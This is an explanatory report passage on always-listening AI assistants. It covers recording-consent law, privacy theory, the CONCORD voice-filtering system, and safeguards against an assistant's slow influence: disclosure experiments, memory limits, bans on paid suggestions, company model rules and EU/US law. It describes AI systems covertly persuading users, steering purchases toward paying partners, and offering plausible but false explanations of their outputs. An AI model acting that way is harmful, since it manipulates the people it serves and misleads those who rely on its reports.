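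Cox's partner said the summary of the session was inaccurate. According to TechSpot, users can retrieve only text, not the audio it came from. Deleting the audio prevents a recording from leaking but leaves a misquoted person without evidence. Only the wearer can edit or delete the summary, and the other person may never learn that it exists.

Although the software favors the wearer's own conversations, these tests show that it doesn't reliably filter out other people's. A few reporters ran the tests on beta software, so the results can't establish how often such failures happen.

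### Whose permission does the law require?

American states differ on how many people in a conversation must agree before it can be recorded. In one-party states such as Texas and New York, someone taking part may record it without telling the others. In all-party states, everyone has to consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* names nine of these, including California, Florida and Illinois. Federal law requires one party's consent but doesn't override stricter state laws.

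The one-party rule covers only conversations the wearer has joined. Under that rule, Cox could have consented to recording his own chat with the barista, but not the barista's chats with other customers. A court would then ask whether those customers could reasonably expect privacy at a café counter, and they probably could not. Someone in a therapy session at home has a much clearer expectation of privacy.

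People who record others often rely on implied consent, the idea that someone who knows about a recording and keeps talking has agreed to it. Dickinson Wright's *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face* points out that this defence needs a noticeable sign of recording, which smart glasses typically lack. Apple's software deletes the audio, but that may not help a wearer much. Workplace Privacy Report, a legal blog, warns that transcribing a conversation can trigger all-party consent rules just as recording it can. No court appears to have ruled on the watch yet.

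Recent lawsuits mostly concern companies rather than wearers. The law firm Paul Hastings says it is unsettled whether an AI transcription service is a third party to the conversation or merely a tool. In one case, a court asked whether Invoca, whose software analyses phone calls, was capable of using the data for its own purposes. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the allegations of undisclosed AI analysis were enough to plead eavesdropping. If Apple really can't access the summaries, that would help it under the court's test, but it wouldn't help a wearer who broke an all-party consent law.

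Other claims look weaker. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim against the dental company Heartland Dental and its call platform. A class action against Granola, an AI note-taker, alleges that the product records meetings without notifying the participants. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks the federal part of that claim faces a significant hurdle, because the Granola user is a party to the meeting and has consented. Citing a suit filed against Meta in March 2026 over its Ray-Ban glasses, the firm also asks whose privacy a company means when it calls a product "designed for privacy".

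California's legislature passed a bill that would have penalised people who used smart glasses to record others without permission in places such as changing rooms. It would also have required wearables to show a light or other sign when recording, starting in 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. He considered its definition of a recording device too broad and noted that state law already bans recording people in private spaces without their consent (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). That ban gives little help to people who never find out they were recorded, which is the problem the light was meant to solve.

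Institutions have acted faster by banning devices from particular places. New York's state courthouses prohibited AI glasses in July 2026, and the courts of England and Wales announced in August that staff would confiscate them at the door, according to Workplace Privacy Report. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that the pub chain Wetherspoon has restricted them too. Smaller places rely on manners, such as the gym described in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), where handwritten signs forbid live streaming but allow members to film their own exercises if nobody else is in view.

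### One remark at dinner

The gym's signs fit a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that each social setting has norms about how information should flow, so information isn't simply private or public. A flow that breaks those norms violates what she calls contextual integrity. To describe a flow, we need to know whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes.

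Suppose Ruth's friend Daniel mentions over dinner that his wife, Mia, is looking for another job. Ruth's watch is listening, and it shares its memory with her kitchen display.

| | At the table | In the memory file | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| About | Mia | Mia | Mia |
| Sender | Daniel | Ruth's watch | The kitchen display |
| Receiver | Ruth and her guests | The assistant | Anyone in the kitchen |
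| Kind of information | A job search | A job search, with the date | A job search and a suggested vacancy |
| Terms | Confidence between friends | Kept until someone deletes it | Spoken when software predicts it will help |

The first flow is normal, even though Mia never agreed to it, because people tell friends about their families. The second goes against Daniel's expectation that his friends would be discreet and forget most of what he said. The third could get Mia fired if her manager happens to be visiting.

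Consent alone is a poor test for this case. Daniel's original remark would look suspect because nobody asked Mia, while the recording would look acceptable if everyone at the table agreed to it, even though none of them could agree on her behalf.

Nissenbaum argues that an information flow that breaks a norm may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice. For example, a dinner guest who is hard of hearing might use Live Rewind to follow the conversation. That breaks a norm against transcribing friends, but it lets the guest take part.

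The theory is less helpful when the norms are changing. Cox reports that some people in the San Francisco Bay Area now assume someone is always recording them. If everyone came to expect this, recording a dinner would break no norm. We would then have to ask whether friends could still confide in each other, and people may disagree about how much of that openness is worth giving up to remember more.

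### CONCORD: keeping half the conversation

Apple tries to protect bystanders by not identifying anyone. Srivastava, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, do the opposite. Their system, CONCORD, recognises its owner's voice so that it can discard everyone else's. Suppose Bob and Alice both use it:

1. Bob's phone compares short stretches of sound with his voice and keeps only the matches. The result is like hearing one side of a phone call.
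2. A language model fills in what it can from his location, calendar and earlier remarks. If Bob says "I'll see you there", the calendar may show where.
3. The model checks what is still missing. For a medicine, it needs the name, dose and frequency.
4. Bob's assistant asks Alice's assistant for the missing detail. Alice's assistant can answer in full or in part, ask Alice first, or refuse.

The last step depends on how sensitive the detail is and how close the two people seem, which the software infers from signs such as first names, titles and endearments. A colleague's assistant gets only ordinary details, and only with Alice's approval. A friend's assistant gets ordinary details automatically and moderately sensitive ones with her approval, while an intimate contact's assistant gets everything.

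In tests on 232 YouTube videos, the voice filter accepted 0.8 percent of the speech it should have rejected. At that rate, an hour of other people's talk would leave about 29 seconds in the owner's transcript. The paper is less clear about how much of the owner's speech the filter misses. It reports both a hit rate of 99.2 percent and a miss rate of about 12 percent, which can't both be right for the same setting.

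The researchers tested the other steps on invented conversations between two people. CONCORD found 91 percent of the missing details. It shared information in 86 percent of the cases where sharing was appropriate and withheld it in 97 percent of those where it wasn't. Its main advantage over a comparison method, in which a language model reasoned and then reviewed its own answer, was that it protected people without refusing nearly everything. The comparison method withheld almost as reliably, at 94 percent, but shared only 12 percent of what it should have.

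In Cox's café, a filter like this would have discarded almost everything the other customers said. It would work less well at Ruth's dinner. Her watch would drop Daniel's remark, but if she replied "Mia's leaving her job?", the news would still end up in the transcript. Daniel's own assistant would also have stored what he said, and it could pass the details to Ruth's assistant without anyone asking Mia.

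Srivastava and colleagues describe a strict lock for items such as bank credentials, but their formula applies it only to people who aren't intimate contacts. This exception is the most worrying part, because a controlling partner would probably count as intimate and could get everything. Friends who own no assistant leave gaps that nobody's software can fill, and they may come under pressure to buy one.

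### When the household disagrees

Suppose Sam and his 15-year-old daughter, Ella, move in with his partner, Ruth. All three now share the kitchen display, so an interruption that helps one can bother the others.

The earlier rule for when to speak can include the effect on Sam. It counted a helpful reminder as a benefit of 1 and an unhelpful one as a harm of 3, which set the threshold for speaking at a 75 percent chance of helping. If every spoken reminder also does 0.5 of harm to Sam, the expected value becomes p − 3(1 − p) − 0.5, where p is the probability that the reminder helps, and the threshold rises to 87.5 percent. If the harm to Sam is 1 or more, the expected value is never positive, so the display should always send the reminder to Ruth's watch instead of saying it aloud.

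Adding up benefits and harms works for noise but not for surveillance. If Ruth and Sam both like to know whom Ella talks to after school, their combined benefit could outweigh her objection every day. Serving the account owner is no better, because it gives one person a record of everyone else's movements. Even Amazon's harmless example, an assistant that tracks whether anyone fed the dog, could produce a log of which child forgot.

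A better starting point is for the assistant to help each person with their own affairs and not use what it observes about one person to serve another. This needs exceptions, since a parent may reasonably want to know that a toddler has opened the front door. Sam may also have good reason to check that Ella is home by ten, but he can set that rule openly, so that she knows what the door sensor reports. The rule doesn't entitle him to a summary of her phone calls.

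The same applies when one member of the household uses the assistant to influence another. Sam might ask the display to discourage Ruth from drinking wine on weekdays. He may be right that she drinks too much, and she may even agree, but she can't judge the reminder properly if it appears to be the assistant's own suggestion. If the display tells her that Sam asked for it, she can take it up with him.

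## Which safeguards and rules could limit the influence?

If Ruth's display shows that the reminder about wine came from Sam, she can take his motives into account. This kind of disclosure also has the best evidence of any safeguard, because two randomised experiments tested it in 2026.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. They told it to argue for a particular position with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but one group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, and the third saw both this label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

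Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, by 13.1 with the label alone and by only 6.3 when people saw the instructions. The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it, since at least 98 percent of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't cut it short, so its length doesn't explain their smaller change of opinion.

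Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, which is roughly what the ineffective label did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's political advertising rules, which require adverts to name their sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. The 57-word warning explained that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy or another political question with an AI that tried to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48 percent on average. Some participants also learned which side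 the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

The 48 percent figure is less certain than it looks. People without a warning changed their answers by 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that change by 2.1 points on average, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may also not be persuasion, because the AI usually argued against people's first answers, and people who start with an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway.

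Both experiments suggest that people resist more when they learn about a possible motive. But both tested open argument about politics, where people on their guard can think of objections. In the sponsored-books experiment, a label and a warning barely reduced the chatbot's effect, and warning people about biased autocomplete made no difference. People have little to argue with when software recommends a novel or finishes a sentence. Most of what Ruth's display shows her is closer to a book recommendation than to a debate about housing, so a notice would probably protect her less than it protected the participants in the political experiments.

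### The hundredth day

Each participant had one conversation and gave an opinion immediately afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their notice may become less effective as people get used to it, and it could lose its benefit completely.

In the earlier example, the effect of a daily remark levels off at 2 points because 5 percent of it fades each day. A notice that always halved the effect would lower the total to 1 point. But if the notice wore off as quickly as the walking suggestions in HeartSteps did, and no longer worked after 27 days, the total by day 100 would be almost exactly 2 points, about the same as if Ruth had never seen a notice.

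Repeating the warning before every remark isn't a good solution. Orchinik and Rand's warning takes about 23 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary speaking rate. If the display made 30 unprompted remarks a day, Ruth would hear more than 11 minutes of warnings. The warning would also be the same whether the remark was about traffic or a shop that pays the display's maker.

A notice is more likely to stay useful if it is rare and adds information. The display could add "this shop pays us" to paid suggestions and show nothing about motives otherwise. The notice could appear as often as necessary, because it would still help users tell paid suggestions from unpaid ones on the hundredth day. This only works if the maker reports its motives honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

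### Shorter sessions and less initiative

A more drastic approach is to make the assistant absent most of the time. *The Pen* describes an ear-worn device that people put away after each task. It has a camera, a microphone and a speaker. Pressing it takes a photo, and holding it down starts a spoken question. An assistant in a pocket can't learn someone's evening habits or choose a moment when they are tired to influence them.

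Six people tried the wearable device for 12 to 30 minutes while reading or working at a whiteboard. They felt more in control than with a device that is always on. Taking it off clearly ended the session, though putting it on marked the start less clearly. One participant felt the session had started only after pressing the device, which suggests that such devices need a sound or vibration to confirm that they are on. Failed photos interrupted people's work, most participants felt uncomfortable talking to the device around others, and some wanted it to be more proactive.

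The study did not test whether shorter sessions reduce influence, and one short trial with six people would be too small to show it. Limiting session length also doesn't restrict what the assistant says during a session, and participants in the British experiment changed their minds within six exchanges.

Ruth may prefer to keep her display but have it speak up less often. A setting for initiative would let her choose how heavily an unwanted interruption counts in the earlier formula for when to speak. If it counts as much as a useful remark, the display speaks when it estimates more than a 50 percent chance of being useful. If it counts nine times as much, the threshold rises to 90 percent. She could choose a different setting for each subject, so that the display spoke up more readily about her tablets than about shopping.

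The objection is that a setting for initiative protects Ruth from nagging better than from bias, because it changes how often the display makes suggestions but not which companies they promote. If 55 percent of its shopping suggestions name one partner, that share could stay the same when it makes half as many. The share could even rise, because a display that estimates usefulness from past acceptances will keep the suggestions Ruth finds hardest to resist.

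### Forgetting what it heard and keeping what it said

An assistant with a shorter memory should have more trouble learning how to influence a particular person. For example, it could delete its observations after 30 days unless Ruth asked it to keep them.

Memory expiry protects Ruth less than the earlier example suggests. In that example, telling apart two prompts that work on her 30 and 40 percent of the time took about 140 days, but only because it required the reliability that researchers want. With 30 days of memory and five attempts a day, the display would have about 75 attempts with each prompt, and picking whichever had worked more often would be right about 90 percent of the time. With one week of memory, it would be right nearly three quarters of the time. Expiry works better against strategies that need a long record, such as learning what Ruth buys when she is unhappy in winter,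 but it can't remove what the company has already trained into the model.

There is better evidence that expiry protects against mistakes. In the tests of office assistants, memory systems that favoured recent items caused fewer failures than those that searched widely through old ones. But if the display deletes everything after a month, it also deletes the record of Ruth's nut allergy.

Under OpenAI's latest behaviour rules, as reported in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what users have told it from what it has inferred, and shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the same person. A display could use this distinction to decide what to keep, storing Ruth's stated allergy and her wish to walk more until she changes them, but letting its guess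 that she is lonely expire.

Deleting memories also destroys evidence of influence. Another safeguard, a readable record of what the assistant suggested and why, is compatible with deletion if the assistant deletes what it has heard but keeps what it has said. For each remark, the record could show the time, the stored notes behind it, any payment and what Ruth did next. It would hold much less about guests than a transcript, although a remark can still reveal something a guest said.

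Few people would read 900 entries a month, but Ruth could read a count, such as "50 of 90 shopping suggestions named the same shop". That would show her a pattern she couldn't notice from any single morning.

The assistant's explanations of its suggestions are the weakest part of the record. KIberblick reports that OpenAI wants its models to answer questions about their use of context completely and correctly, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its output. It would be safer for ordinary software to record which notes and instructions the model received. Even then, the user would know what went into a suggestion but not which part determined it.

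### What the assistant is trained for, and who pays

A record helps Ruth discover bias afterwards, but better training goals might prevent it. The display's maker could reward it for her progress towards goals she set in January, or for purchases she says she is glad of a month later, rather than for each suggestion she accepts.

There is some evidence that developers can reduce unwanted behaviour in their models once they decide to measure it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI now tests its models for emotional reliance, meaning signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. After an update to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, the company found in its tests 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. These tests graded the model's responses, so they don't show whether users became less attached.

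Every measure that could replace acceptance has a weakness. A display that earned points for Ruth's steps might nag her or shame her in front of her family. Asking her later what she regrets would catch some bad purchases, but not changes she has come to like. Using several measures would make it harder for the software to score well by exploiting one, but the company would still need to check for harms that none of them cover.

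A ban on paid influence would remove one of the strongest reasons for a maker to steer its users. A label did little to protect the people choosing books, which is a reason to ban the practice instead of only disclosing it.

A ban on paid influence would need to define payment, which is difficult. If the ban covers only fees from outside companies, Amazon's assistant could still favour Amazon's shop. If it covers every commercial benefit, a coffee machine maker could hardly recommend its own replacement filters. The ban would also need to cover commissions, free products and deals between companies with the same owner. Even a perfect ban would not stop influence that arises from training an assistant on whether users accept its suggestions, because nobody pays for that influence. Rosenberg's proposal to ban control loops would go further because it concerns the method of influence as well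 as the sponsor.

The best objection to a ban is that advertising makes devices cheaper. If a partner's commissions are worth €40 a year per household, the maker may add that amount to the price of the display, and some people won't be able to afford it. A narrower rule would forbid unprompted paid suggestions but allow clearly labelled offers when Ruth asks where to buy something. This would keep some of the revenue and protect her when she hasn't decided to shop.

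### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that build assistants often use someone else's language model, so the model developer's rules also matter. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

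The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the choice between what a user wants now and what they might want after reflection. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allows the model to point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Ruth's display could therefore remind her, on her fortieth evening of videos, that she had wanted to walk more, but it would still have to play the video if she asked.

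In *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over rules, because a rigid rule can fail to serve its purpose in a new situation. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and not to encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

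That is a good test for slow influence, because it applies to patterns as well as single remarks. A display whose suggestions favoured an undisclosed partner would fail it even if every suggestion were accurate. But a tester can't easily check whether a model has applied the test. A rule such as "don't return to a refused subject for 30 days" is cruder, but software can count the violations. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate, and that they make sense where a lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. A home assistant with a commercial sponsor seems to be such a case.

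OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. The company's red lines also forbid anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left these red lines unchanged.

Both sets of rules become weaker when another company builds the device. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises users of its own products transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but it only encourages outside developers to do the same. Developers' instructions, which users may never see, also take priority over users' instructions. The maker of Ruth's display could include "mention our partner where relevant" in its instructions. The ban on manipulation would still apply, but the maker could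 argue that recommending a decent shop isn't manipulation.

Published rules also describe what a company is aiming for, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its rules in 84 percent of tests on average and GPT-4.1 in 79 percent, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Much better models have since replaced both, and OpenAI has rewritten its rules, so these scores mainly show that outsiders can do such an audit. The shopping deal is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so provide little guidance on difficult cases.

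### Could slow influence break the law?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. A system falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
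3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under that clause, a regulator could protect Ruth's father, who has dementia, without proving that anyone used a hidden technique.

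The ban does not require the harm to come from one conversation. The Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time, though in a passage about vulnerable people. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines include cumulative effects among the factors for judging whether harm is significant, along with severity, duration and reversibility. They also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them.

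So a series of harmless-looking steps could meet the definition in principle. For example, an assistant might spend a year discouraging a lonely man from calling his friends while prompting him late at night to buy things, until his savings are gone. The financial loss would be significant, and a regulator could argue that the timing of the prompts exploited his judgement.

Ruth's case is much weaker. If the shopping deal costs her €4 a week, she loses about €200 a year, which is probably not significant harm to one person. Across a million households, that is about €200 million a year. The article covers harm to groups too, but a regulator that added up many small losses would be testing how far the ban extends. It would also have to show that the display caused purchases people wouldn't otherwise have made. A holdout group could show this for users as a whole, but not for Ruth.

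The ban also permits some influence that benefits people. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission doesn't consider it likely to cause significant harm, even though quitting may be stressful. Such a chatbot could still be manipulative by the standards this report uses for alignment, so the legal ban is narrower than the ethical objection.

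American law handles small, widespread losses more easily. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A display that presented paid suggestions as neutral advice could well be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial.

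The maker would reply that Ruth could easily avoid the loss by muting the display or comparing prices, but that reply is weaker if she didn't know about the deal. The law is much less useful when the harm isn't financial, because the Commission doesn't ordinarily treat emotional or other subjective harm as enough to make a practice unfair. It might not recognise any injury if a display convinced Ruth she was a bad sleeper or gradually changed her opinion of a tax policy.

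### What restraint costs

All these limits could be criticized as paternalistic. An adult may like being nudged, want a display that remembers everything and not care whether a shop pays for its advice. If the rules restrict these things anyway, someone else is deciding which influences are good for her, which the safeguards were meant to prevent.

The charge applies much more to some safeguards than to others. A setting for initiative, a readable record and a notice about payment all leave the decision to Ruth. An expiry date for memories does too if she can switch it off. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly places as many instructions as possible at a level that users can override, to avoid being paternalistic. Defaults still matter, since few people change them. The company has to choose some default, and a reserved one is easier to correct because Ruth will notice if the display is too quiet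 about something she cares about, but may not notice if it has been steering her.

A ban on paid suggestions would prevent a user from choosing a cheaper display with adverts, which she might prefer. It is still easier to defend than a ban on something she does herself, because it mainly restricts the company.

More reserved assistants also do less good. The display in the earlier example caught 9 of the 10 moments a day when help was needed and made about 20 unwanted remarks. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 6 and makes 2 unwanted remarks. If unwanted remarks still count three times as much as useful ones, the day's total improves from −51 to 0. Ruth is better off, but she loses three useful remarks a day. If one of them would have told her that her father hadn't taken his heart tablets, the total is misleading, because that remark counts the same as a traffic warning.

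Warnings can have similar drawbacks. The warning that protected people from a political chatbot might also make them resist an AI that is correcting a conspiracy theory or giving sound medical advice. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this, and they call for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it. A health service that openly said it aimed to get people vaccinated could face the same reaction, while an organisation that hid its aims would avoid it.

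Restraint is therefore easiest to justify for shopping and politics, where someone else often gains from a change in Ruth's behaviour and she loses little if the display doesn't prompt her. It is hardest to justify for her father's tablets, because one missed reminder could put him in hospital.
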